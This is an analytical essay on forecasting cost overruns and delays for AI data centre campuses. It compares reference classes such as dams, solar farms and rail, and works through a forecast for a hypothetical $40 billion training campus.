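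Data centre developers have a similar reason to promise early dates, because an AI company short of computing power will favour whoever offers it soonest. *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어⋯전력난·자금 부담 탓* (정, 2026) cites an October 2026 Financial Times report that AI companies had turned to inexperienced developers without properly checking their plans and finances. But contracts can discourage false promises, because a late developer may lose its only customer, a risk few dam promoters face. 정 also reports that Anthropic might cancel a $45 billion deal with the British company Nscale if Nscale fails to finance its West Virginia campus or misses the delivery deadline.

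Estimates of the share of data centres that open late vary widely. Ansar puts it at nine in ten. nPlan's *The Data Center Delivery Problem*, a vendor white paper, says 60 percent slip by more than three months. Latitude Media (2026) reports Sightline's finding that only 26 percent of 110 projects due in 2025 were delayed into 2026.

Different definitions may explain much of the gap. If Sightline counted projects as late only when they slipped into the next calendar year, it left out any that were due in March and opened in July. Ansar's average delay of 34 percent would add about four months to a one-year project. If due dates were spread evenly over the year, that delay would push about a third of one-year projects into the next year, which is not far from Sightline's 26 percent. A 34 percent delay would push about two thirds of two-year projects into the next year, so the figures agree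 only if most of the projects were quick to build.

The third argument is that much of a campus is ordinary heavy construction. ThinkSet, a consultancy's magazine, notes that a very large data centre's electrical systems, such as substations and backup generators, can cost as much as the rest of the structure. Power is also a common source of delay. In September 2026, Oracle told people involved in its New Mexico campus that the electricity might arrive late, but Oracle kept the planned opening date.

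This is a good argument for using construction data, but not dam data. Transmission lines and fossil-fuel power stations are closer to what a campus needs, and Flyvbjerg and Gardner found that neither has a fat tail of extreme overruns. A campus that depended on a new nuclear reactor would face a greater risk of them.

Haste may make construction go worse than usual. Edward Merrow, a consultant who studied 318 industrial megaprojects, lists schedule pressure among the seven main mistakes behind overruns. Locatelli reports Merrow's finding that costs could miss the estimate by 50 percent or more when early planning was poor. AI companies have stronger reasons to hurry than most owners because their chips lose value so fast. A company that starts building before finishing the design takes the risk Merrow describes.

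### The case against

The best reason not to apply a dam's overrun to a whole AI campus is that most of the campus's budget goes on computers. If the buildings and power equipment cost twice as much as planned and the computers cost what the supplier quoted, the total would rise by only about a third. A dam has no comparable purchase to limit its overall percentage overrun.

But a fixed price protects the buyer only after the contract is signed. A company that announces a campus for 2029 may not yet have ordered its chips, and the supplier may not have designed them. Even under a signed contract, a potential cost overrun can become a delay instead, as happened with Aurora. For chips that lose a quarter of their value each year, the delay may be worse than the overrun.

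Another argument is that a campus, like a solar farm, consists of repeated units. The chips, racks and halls within one site are often nearly identical. Abilene has eight buildings and Saline has three of the same size, so a crew can learn from the first building and finish the next one faster.

The units in an AI campus are less standard than solar panels. A panel made this year will usually fit a frame designed for last year's, but a new generation of chips may need more power per rack and a different cooling system. Turner & Townsend's *AI data centre rush raises alarm over construction supply chain* warns that suppliers may not be ready for the move from air-cooled halls to denser, liquid-cooled ones. Liquid cooling requires pipes, pumps and heat exchangers that an air-cooled hall does not have, and workers who know how to install them.

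If new chips come out every year and a campus takes 18 months to build, its designers must either commit to chips they have not seen or leave room for changes. Because the halls share a standard design, a late change to the cooling or a mistake in the design would affect every hall. Locatelli blames nuclear power's poor record partly on a lack of standardisation in both the plants and their supply chains. AI campuses are more standardised than nuclear plants, but their supply chains may not be. The solar record is therefore a reasonable guide to the later halls of one campus, but too optimistic for the first halls built around a new chip.

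The last argument is that capacity opens in phases. Abilene had two buildings running while work continued on the other six, so a delay to the last building would not have idled the first. Three Gorges had the same advantage, since its first generator started more than five years before the last of the original 26. But its builders had to work for a decade before they could sell any power, whereas a campus can earn money within a year or two.

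Building in phases helps less if the owner wants the whole site for one training run. A company that needs eight buildings of linked chips has to wait for the eighth or train a smaller model. It can still use the finished buildings for experiments and for serving customers. So a campus might open on time by most measures while the training run it was built for starts late.

Phases also let an owner stop early. MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises* reports that the Stargate partners halted planned sites in Britain and Norway and decided not to expand Abilene. Stopping early limits losses in a way that abandoning a half-built dam does not. But it can also make spending look low compared with the first announcement. If a company plans ten similar buildings for $10 billion and builds six for $7 billion, it has spent 30 percent less than it announced but about 17 percent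 more than the $6 billion planned for those six.

These arguments favour estimating the costs of a campus's computers and buildings separately. The dam record is a poor guide to the cost of the computers and a somewhat pessimistic one for the buildings. It is more useful as a warning about delays, because a single missing part, such as a grid connection, can hold up everything else.

### Choosing a reference class

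Any project belongs to many classes. An AI campus is a construction project, a data centre, an IT project and a large equipment purchase. Each class has a different record of cost overruns, so the choice of class can determine the forecast.

Philosophers call the question of which class to compare a project with the reference class problem, and John Venn discussed it in *The Logic of Chance* in 1866. The problem is most obvious for those who define probability as a frequency, since a frequency has to be counted within some class. Hájek (2007) argued in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that it also affects the other main theories of probability, at least in the versions informative enough to guide decisions. He thought part of the problem disappears once people accept that probabilities are always relative to a condition. An overrun can then have one probability given that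 the project is a data centre and another given that it costs over $10 billion, without contradiction. But he conceded that this does not settle which probability to act on.

Forecasters face the same difficulty in choosing a reference class. The LessWrong post *Multitudinous outside views* uses the example of predicting how long the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un will live. A forecaster could look at North Korean men, whose life expectancy is 68, or at Kim's family, in which his brother died at 46, his father at 70 and his grandfather at 82. The forecaster could also look at dictators of small countries, or at dictators of small nuclear powers who know what happened to Gaddafi, a class that includes only Kim. The post argues that people choose a class using a model of what matters, so the outside view always contains some inside view.

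That leaves room for abuse. *The Outside View isn't magic*, also on LessWrong, describes "reference class tennis", in which the two sides of a dispute keep insisting or denying that an example belongs in the class. An AI company could choose solar farms, citing the repeated halls on its campus, and a critic could choose nuclear plants, citing the custom power supply. Both similarities would be real, but each side would have known what number its class would give before choosing it.

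The evidence on overruns is mixed even when the reference class is limited to data centres. nPlan, which sells a remedy for overruns, says a $1 billion data centre routinely ends up costing $1.3 billion. But the industry records that Federal Reserve economists used show no strong tendency for project values to rise.

Some writers on LessWrong and the EA Forum have proposed a stricter test. The new case should differ from the members of the class no more than they differ from one another. Otherwise, the forecaster is only drawing an analogy. An AI campus fails this test when the class is dams. Dams vary enormously in size and purpose, but they all have a wall fitted to a valley. A campus has no such wall, and two thirds of its budget goes to processors. A new substation for the campus passes easily when the class is substations. Other forecasters reply that similarity is a matter of degree,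 and that even using last year to predict this year takes judgement. That is true, but the test still helps to show when a precise-looking percentage rests on a loose comparison.

Locatelli similarly thinks reference class forecasting does not apply to nuclear plant designs that are radically different from past ones. For designs that differ less, he suggests comparing construction times instead of budgets, because times need no adjustment for inflation, exchange rates or financing.

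Kahneman advised trying several reference classes. In an interview quoted by Conversable Economist (2023), he said that if their statistics agree, the forecast is probably about right, and if they do not, "you need to do some more thinking". By that standard, the schedule is easier to forecast than the cost. Average delays were 44 percent for dams and 34 percent for Ansar's data centres, and Aurora's hardware took about 50 percent longer than planned. Chinese roads and railways are an exception, with an average delay of about 6 percent.

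Taking a simple average of the classes is a weaker remedy. The average of 1 percent for solar farms and 96 percent for dams is about 49 percent, which is far from both figures. The average also changes whenever a forecaster adds a class, and averaging the two dam samples would count many of the same dams twice. Commenters on *Multitudinous outside views* recommended giving less weight to less relevant or overlapping classes, but choosing the weights also requires judgement, and a forecaster can adjust them until the answer looks right.

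The post's author replied that understanding the causes matters more than finding better weights. For an AI campus, that means using separate reference classes for the buildings, the power supply and the computers. The forecaster still has to choose those classes, but it is much easier to answer what usually happens to substations than what an AI campus is like.

To avoid the temptation to pick a convenient answer, the forecaster can write down the reference classes, the baseline and the rule for combining them before looking up any overruns. This does not make a badly chosen class suitable, and anyone who has read about dams and solar farms already knows roughly what overrun each will give. In that case, the next best option is to publish the forecast under every class considered, so that readers can see how much it depends on the choice.

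An analyst who makes many forecasts can test which reference classes best predicted the results of past projects, penalising classes so narrow that they fit by luck. Roth and Tolbert argue in *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* that making many predictions at once makes it easier to choose a reference class, although the same tools cannot solve the problem for an individual case. A bank that finances hundreds of data centres could learn which classes work, but someone forecasting the cost of one enormous campus has to rely on argument.

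### Projects that never finish

Even a well-chosen class leaves out unfinished projects, because they have no final overrun to calculate. This creates survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group by the members that finished. The study of uniqueness bias, for example, included only completed projects.

Suppose a company approves ten campuses at $1 billion each. Seven open at an average cost of $1.2 billion, and the company abandons the other three after spending $200 million on each. An overrun database would record a 20 percent overrun. But the company has spent $9 billion on seven campuses that it expected to get for $7 billion, which is 29 percent more, and it has 30 percent less capacity than it planned. The 20 percent figure may also understate the typical overrun, since the three abandoned campuses were probably heading for the largest overruns.

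The effect on dates is larger. A P80 schedule based on finished projects gives the date by which 80 percent of them opened. If a third of planned campuses are never built, the chance that a given plan produces a working campus by that date is only 53 percent.

Recent counts of failed AI sites are hard to use because they mix different outcomes. Fortune reported that opponents had delayed or stopped at least 75 American projects, worth over $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026. For the same quarter, BCLP's *Compounding complexity in the data center build phase* (2026) counts at least 20 cancellations, worth $42 billion. If the two counts cover similar projects, about a quarter of the 75 were cancelled.

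Writers can also turn delays into cancellations when they repeat a story. Christian (2026), in *There Are Signs of Serious Trouble in the Data Center Industry*, cited the Financial Times and wrote that 47 large projects had fallen through in 2026. 정, summarising the same story, wrote that developers had delayed or withdrawn the projects or failed to get approval. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros (2026) rejected the claim that half of the American capacity due in 2026 would be delayed or cancelled, and recommended checking each project's filings instead. They traced the claim to a Bloomberg article and wrote that other outlets had then shortened it to say that half of all data centres were cancelled.

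Data center cancellations rose from six in 2024 to 25 in 2025, according to a count by The Economist that BCLP cites. Community opposition stopped 16 projects in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier, according to the climate company Relae (Johnson, 2026, *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*). Local governments refused seven of the 16 and banned four through zoning, and developers withdrew the other five (McLaren, 2026, *Data center cancellations double*). Bernstein expects the pace of cancellations to increase into 2027 (The Tribune, *Data center pipeline faces construction delays, cancellations to mount through 2027*).

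These counts leave out how many projects were planned, so they are not rates. The Federal Reserve economists treat a project as abandoned after four years in planning without a start, so nobody can calculate the abandonment rate for projects announced in 2025 until 2029. Christian reports Bernstein's view that only about 35 percent of planned facilities are feasible, which would mean a failure rate about twice the historical one.

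The one-in-three figure and Bernstein's estimate both concern planned projects. The risk of abandonment should be much lower once construction has started, so a forecaster should check that first. Sightline found that of the 16 gigawatts due to open worldwide in 2026, only about 5 were under construction early in the year.

A dam designed for one valley is of little use in another, but an AI company that loses a site can install the same chips elsewhere if it can find the power. A forecast of AI training therefore needs the probability that the company will get a cluster of the planned size, which is higher than the probability that a particular campus will open.

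## A worked forecast for a gigawatt training campus

Suppose a company approves a training campus on 1 January 2027, starts building the same day and plans to have the whole site running 24 months later. The campus has a budget of $40 billion in January 2027 prices. These figures and everything in the table are assumptions.

| Input | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Computers and networking | $24 billion |
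| Site works: buildings, cooling, power supply and land | $16 billion |
| Average overrun on the computers | +5% |
| Average overrun on the site works | +40% |
| Useful life of the computers | 4 years |
| Useful life of the site works | 15 years |
| Length of one training run on the whole cluster | 4 months |

At $26 billion of computers per gigawatt, this cluster would have about 0.92 gigawatts of IT power, and the site would draw about 1.1 gigawatts in total. Computers make up 60 percent of the budget here, compared with 68 percent in Epoch AI's typical campus and the 70 percent that Brandsaas and colleagues assume based on national spending in 2024. The lower share would suit a company that also has to build its own power station.

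### Applying the dam uplift to the whole budget

The P80 uplift for large dams is 99 percent, which would raise the budget to $79.6 billion. The campus would exceed that figure far less often than one time in five, so it is too high to be the campus's P80.

If the computers cost what the supplier quoted, the campus would cost $79.6 billion only if the site works cost $55.6 billion, about 3.5 times their budget. In the study by Ansar and colleagues, one dam in ten cost more than three times its estimate. So even if the site works were as risky as a dam, the campus would have less than a 10 percent chance of costing that much. Applying the dam uplift to the site works alone gives a total of $55.8 billion, a pessimistic but possible forecast.

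### A separate rate for each part

With the assumed rates, the forecast is:

computers: $24 billion × 1.05 = $25.2 billion

site works: $16 billion × 1.40 = $22.4 billion

total: $47.6 billion, or 19 percent over budget

The next table shows the same sum with lower and higher rates. For the computers, the low rate is −10 percent, in case chip prices fall before the company orders, and the high rate is +30 percent, the median overrun on orders for rail vehicles. For the site works, the low rate is +6 percent, the average that Ansar and colleagues give for fossil-fuel power stations, and the high rate is +100 percent, roughly the P80 for dams.

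| | Site works +6% | Site works +40% | Site works +100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers −10% | $38.6 billion | $44.0 billion | $53.6 billion |
| Computers +5% | $42.2 billion | $47.6 billion | $57.2 billion |
| Computers +30% | $48.2 billion | $53.6 billion | $63.2 billion |

The rate for the site works matters most. Going from the low rate to the high one adds $15.0 billion to the total, compared with $9.6 billion for the computers. The site works have the larger effect because their range of rates is wider, even though each percentage point adds only $160 million, compared with $240 million for the computers. The split between the two matters least. If the computers made up 70 percent of the budget, the central forecast would fall by $1.4 billion, to $46.2 billion.

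Better data could narrow the range for the site works, but little has been published. Turner & Townsend's *Data centre cost trends* (2025) reports that the cost per watt of building ordinary air-cooled data centres rose by 5.5 percent in a year. For AI sites, it found widely varying costs and no extensive global benchmarks.

The rates in the table exclude inflation. If the average payment for site works is made a year after approval and prices rise by 5.5 percent, inflation adds about $1.2 billion. A final bill of $48.8 billion would then match the central forecast.

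### Weighting several reference classes

A single rate gives no P50 or P80, so this forecast combines the records of several kinds of project. Fossil-fuel power stations would be a good class for the site works, but Ansar and colleagues had only an average for them. Roads, railways and dams have published percentiles and can stand in. Roads are ordinary civil works with few extreme overruns, railways include a lot of electrical equipment, and dams are heavy custom construction.

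Assume weights of 40 percent for roads, 40 percent for rail and 20 percent for dams. With the 2020 British figures for roads and rail, the uplifts for the site works are:

P50 = 0.4 × 16 + 0.4 × 19 + 0.2 × 26 = 19 percent

P80 = 0.4 × 47 + 0.4 × 60 + 0.2 × 99 = 63 percent

mean = 0.4 × 22 + 0.4 × 30 + 0.2 × 96 = 40 percent

The 40 percent rate used above comes from the mean. For the computers, the forecast uses a P50 of zero, a P80 of +15 percent and a mean of +5 percent. No good reference class supports these three numbers. They represent a company that has a fixed price for most of its chips but has not yet ordered all of them.

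The table adds the two parts together and shows what happens when the weights change.

| Weights for roads, rail and dams | Campus P50 | Campus P80 | Campus mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 0, 0 | $42.6 billion | $51.1 billion | $44.7 billion |
| 50, 50, 0 | $42.8 billion | $52.2 billion | $45.4 billion |
| 40, 40, 20 | $43.1 billion | $53.6 billion | $47.6 billion |
| 25, 25, 50 | $43.5 billion | $55.8 billion | $51.0 billion |
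| 0, 0, 100 | $44.2 billion | $59.4 billion | $56.6 billion |

Changing the weights from those in the top row to those in the bottom row moves the P50 by only $1.6 billion, but it moves the mean by almost $12 billion. Two forecasters who disagree about whether a campus is like a dam should therefore give similar median costs but differ over how much to set aside for an extreme overrun.

The P80 column is rough for two reasons. First, it averages percentiles. Pooling the projects in the chosen proportions and reading the P80 from the combined list would be better, but the lists are private. Second, adding the P80 for the computers to the P80 for the site works assumes that both overrun together. If the two costs were unrelated and each followed a lognormal curve, a common shape for cost data, the campus P80 would be about $2 billion lower. Some connection is likely, since a late change of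 chip can raise the price of the computers and force a redesign of the cooling.

A reserve in the budget would also lower the result, because the road and rail uplifts apply to estimates without one. If the $16 billion included a reserve of $1.5 billion, the P80 for the site works would be about $23.6 billion instead of $26.0 billion.

### The schedule

Delays need their own forecast, since a campus can be late without going over budget. The table applies several records to the 24-month plan.

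| Record | Calculation | Months |
|---|---|---|
| American data centres, by project value | 19.15 + 2.15 × ln(40) | 27 |
| Median delay for large dams | 24 × 1.27 | 30 |
| Ansar's average for data centres | 24 × 1.34 | 32 |
| Slowest tenth of American data centres over $250 million | – | 35 or more |
| P80 delay for large dams | 24 × 1.66 | 40 |

The formula in the top row comes from Brandsaas and colleagues, who related construction time to a project's value in billions of dollars. It does not use the company's own plan, so an optimistic schedule cannot distort it. But a $40 billion campus is far outside the range of their data. Only 48 of their completed projects were worth over $250 million, and most large plans in the sample were worth less than $1 billion.

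The midpoint between 27 and 32 months gives a P50 of about 30 months, or 1 July 2029. The P80, midway between 35 and 40 months, is about 37 months, or 1 February 2030. These are judgements, and another forecaster could reasonably move either date by a few months. Both dates assume that the company finishes the campus. Brandsaas and colleagues found that owners abandon only a small share of projects after construction starts. If that share is 5 percent, the chance of a working campus by 1 February 2030 falls from 80 to 76 percent.

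A forecaster could use several recent counts of late projects to check the chance of any delay, but not to set a P80, because the counts don't help much with the length of a delay. Semafor's *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (2026) reports that, besides the 26 percent of projects delayed in Sightline's 2025 figures, another 10 percent had quietly changed their target dates. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* describes a satellite survey of sites due in 2026, and Oxford Smith School's *35-50% of planned AI data centres are behind schedule* (2026) gives a similar range.

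*The Great AI Infrastructure Buildout* (Ansar, Lezak and Wolf, 2026), the white paper behind the Oxford headline, instead measures how much of the capacity that property firms expected was delivered by developers. The shares in its four markets range from 38 to 70 percent, and at least two are too low. The 52 percent for Europe's main markets compares nine months of deliveries with a full-year forecast. At the same pace, the full year would have reached about 70 percent. The 38 percent for Asia-Pacific comes from dividing expected growth up to 2030 into equal yearly amounts. If capacity grew by a constant percentage instead, the expected growth in the first year would be 3.2 gigawatts, not 4.2, and the share would be about 50 percent.

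Details about the particular project can justify moving the dates. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, argue that delays are concentrated among new developers and projects that have barely started. Their own forecast of the capacity that the largest cloud companies would build for themselves by the end of 2026 had changed by only about 1 percent in six months. They sell that forecast, and its stability does not show that companies met their original schedules, because it may already have assumed later dates. But they give specific examples. A developer with no American record planned to build the first 50 megawatts of a New Jersey site in four months, and they estimated that it needed 10 or 11. Oracle had told investors that its New Mexico campus would have power in the first half of 2027, but they expected power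 in 2029 because a gas pipeline had no approved route.

If the hypothetical campus had an experienced builder, a signed grid connection and transformers on order, a reasonable P50 might be 27 months. If its power station depended on an unapproved pipeline, even 37 months could be too early.

### From the campus to one training run

A delay costs money even if every contractor keeps to its price. Epoch AI's model uses yearly rates of 24 percent for computers and 13 percent for buildings. At those rates, each month of delay in the central forecast would cost about $500 million on the computers and $240 million on the site works. A six-month delay with all the chips already delivered would cost about $4.5 billion, more than half as much as the $7.6 billion overrun. If the company could postpone delivery of the chips, the loss would be closer to $1.5 billion.

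Ansar told Fierce Network that a three-month delay can wipe out a data centre's net present value. Three months of idle equipment would cost this campus about $2.2 billion, or 5 percent of its price. That loss would wipe out the campus's net present value only if the owner expected a very thin profit, or if the delay also drove away customers or led to penalties.

The next table shows the cost of one training run, based on the share it uses of the computers' four-year life and the site works' 15-year life. It excludes energy and staff costs, and it assumes that the company receives the chips on the original date, so each month of delay takes a month off the computers' useful life.

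| Case | Computers | Site works | Cost of the run | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As planned | $2.00 billion | $0.36 billion | $2.36 billion | – |
| Central cost, on time | $2.10 billion | $0.50 billion | $2.60 billion | +10% |
| Central cost, six months late | $2.40 billion | $0.50 billion | $2.90 billion | +23% |
| P80 cost, 13 months late | $3.15 billion | $0.58 billion | $3.73 billion | +58% |
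| As planned, but chips last three years | $2.67 billion | $0.36 billion | $3.02 billion | +28% |
| As planned, but the run takes six months | $3.00 billion | $0.53 billion | $3.53 billion | +50% |

A 19 percent overrun on the campus raises the cost of the run by only 10 percent, because most of the extra money goes into buildings that outlast many generations of models. The life of the chips and the length of the run each affect that cost more than the whole construction overrun does. The row that combines the P80 cost with a 13-month delay shows a bad case, not the P80 for the run, because the chance of both happening together depends on how closely they are correlated.

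Someone forecasting the cost of a model should therefore spend more effort estimating how long the chips will stay useful and how long the training run will take than estimating construction costs. Construction costs matter more than either of these to a lender financing the campus.

### What Three Gorges adds to the forecast

Adding one case to a reference class changes the mean by a simple amount:

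change in mean = (new result − old mean) / (old number of cases + 1)

Adding Three Gorges to the 245 dams, using its 14 percent budget growth since 1994, changes their mean overrun of 96 percent by (14 − 96) / 246, or −0.33 percentage points, to 95.7 percent. The reported mean may be too high, since the study's regional averages imply about 89 percent, but starting from 89 gives almost the same change, −0.30 points. Using the 137 percent growth since 1992 instead would raise the 96 percent mean by 0.17 points.

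Adding Three Gorges changes the dam mean by a third of a percentage point. With a 20 percent weight for dams, that changes the campus forecast by about $11 million out of $47.6 billion. The change is too small to matter because the dam mean is so imprecise. Ansar and colleagues report a standard deviation of 360 percentage points of overrun, so the mean of 245 dams has a standard error of about 23 points, some 70 times the effect of adding Three Gorges.

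A single case cannot set a base rate, because a base rate describes how often something happens across many cases. Three Gorges alone doesn't show how much overruns vary between projects, and the forecast would depend on which project was chosen. Somebody who picked the Višegrad dam instead would expect an overrun of 5,142 percent. People also tend to pick famous projects, which are famous because they are unusual.

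A well-documented case is more useful for finding errors of measurement, and the errors people have made about Three Gorges would be just as easy to make about a campus. If the owner announced a final cost of $56 billion, including $5 billion for an added hall, $2.2 billion of interest and $1.2 billion of inflation, a reporter might call it a 40 percent overrun when the like-for-like overrun was 19 percent.

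### How to score the forecast

The forecaster can prevent that confusion by publishing the terms before construction starts. For this campus, the record would contain:

- **Estimate:** the $40 billion that the board approved on 1 January 2027, with any reserve listed separately.
- **Forecast:** a P50 of $43.1 billion and a P80 of $53.6 billion, with opening dates of 1 July 2029 and 1 February 2030.
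- **Scope:** every building, the power station and 0.92 gigawatts of IT power. The scorer subtracts the cost of later additions.
- **Price basis:** January 2027 prices, using a named construction index for the site works, without interest.
- **Opening:** the first day on which the installed computers can run at full power, not the day of a ceremony or the opening of one hall.
- **Abandonment:** the date forecast counts as missed, and the scorer reports the money spent separately instead of treating it as a saving.

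It is tempting to judge a P80 simply by whether the project stayed within it, but then a forecaster could look good by always naming a huge sum. That error has a price too. A British transport official told Flyvbjerg and colleagues in 2012 that, as cost control improved, the official uplifts were turning out too high. A fairer score penalises misses in both directions. For a P80 forecast, it is:

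penalty = 0.8 × (actual − forecast) if the cost is above the forecast

penalty = 0.2 × (forecast − actual) if the cost is below it

Either the weighted forecast or the dam-uplift forecast can score better on a single campus, depending on what the campus costs. If the like-for-like cost is $50 billion, the weighted P80 of $53.6 billion gets a penalty of 0.7, the dam-uplift forecast of $79.6 billion gets 5.9, and the unadjusted budget gets 8.0. If the cost is $80 billion, the weighted forecast gets 21.1 and the dam-uplift forecast gets 0.3.

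The score becomes informative over many projects. Of ten campuses, about eight should stay within their P80 budgets. If five or fewer did, the P80s were probably too low, since accurate P80s would produce that result about 3 percent of the time. That calculation treats overruns at different campuses as independent, but a single chip shortage could push all ten over budget.

### Existing forecasting questions

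Forecasting sites already have questions about the cost of AI training, but mostly about its size rather than overruns. Metaculus' *What will the most expensive AI training run be* (2023) covers several years, with answers in millions of dollars. For the one year resolved so far, the forecasters' median was $128 million, and the middle half of their distribution ran from $60 million to $214 million. The answer was $178 million, within that range but 39 percent above the median. Metaculus shows medians of $379 million and $873 million for two later periods. The scale stops at $1 billion, so it can't distinguish a forecast of $1.1 billion from one of $5 billion.

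Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, has a yes-or-no version, *Will any frontier-class model training run be announced with >$1B total compute*, which covers the period to the end of 2026. A developer's own statement, a credible academic estimate, or a calculation by Epoch AI from the amount of computation and the market price of chip-hours can settle it. The last method could decide the result, because Cottier and colleagues found that costs based on rental prices are about twice those based on the amortised price of owned chips. A run that cost its developer $600 million might therefore count as a billion-dollar run. The market showed a 55 percent chance, but nobody had yet traded in it.

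Manifold's *$100B AI training cluster before 2029?*, which traders at one point gave an 82 percent chance, is worded more carefully. It counts computers, buildings, cooling and networking but not the power plant. The parts must be linked and training one model, and their value is measured in nominal dollars after depreciation. Suppose a company buys a $110 billion cluster in two equal halves a year apart, and its value falls by 28 percent a year. When the second half arrives, the first is worth $39.6 billion and the total is $94.6 billion. The answer would be "no", although the company had spent $110 billion.

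Other questions ask about capacity or plans:

- Good Judgment Open's *As of 18 December 2026, how powerful will the largest announced frontier* (2025) concerns American sites planned for completion by the end of 2030. It names the Epoch AI table, the settings and the hour at which somebody will read it. But a company could change the answer by announcing a bigger site, without building anything.
- FutureSearch's *How many gigawatts of total AI data center capacity will OpenAI have* (2026) asks about working capacity at the end of 2027 and forecasts about 2.2 gigawatts.
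- RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) sets a threshold of 10^27 operations before June 2027. A cost overrun would not affect the answer unless it forced the developer to shrink or delay the run.
- Manifold's *In 2024, will OpenAI/Microsoft confirm plans to build a supercomputer* needed only confirmation of a plan. It resolved "no", and OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate in January 2025, just after the deadline.

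The wording of a forecast question should fix the date on which the source is read and say whether later corrections count, because even a good source can change its figures. On 17 April 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) put the Abilene campus at 0.6 gigawatts of working capacity. Five days later, Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) cut the estimate to about 0.3 gigawatts after a post by Oracle, and moved the expected opening of the last two buildings from July to November. The answer to a question about Abilene's capacity in mid-April would have depended on the day somebody checked.

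Another Manifold question, about power contracts for data centres, has rules worth copying. Its creator fixed the wording, criteria and closing date before seeing any trades, promised not to trade, and allowed only publicly accessible sources.

None of these questions is about whether a campus met its approved budget or its first schedule. A schedule question would be fairly easy to write, because Epoch AI tracks the start of construction and power milestones from satellite images, permits and company statements. It dates each milestone to the earliest point when the site should have reached it, so some dates are likely to be too early.

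Cost is harder to verify, because the capital costs in the same database come from Epoch AI's models, not from company accounts. A suitable question for the hypothetical campus would be "Will the cost of the approved scope, in January 2027 prices and without interest, exceed $53.6 billion?" Resolving it would require an audited total or a lender's final report. If neither is public by an agreed date, the question should be cancelled, because answering "no" would count any undisclosed overrun as a project within budget.
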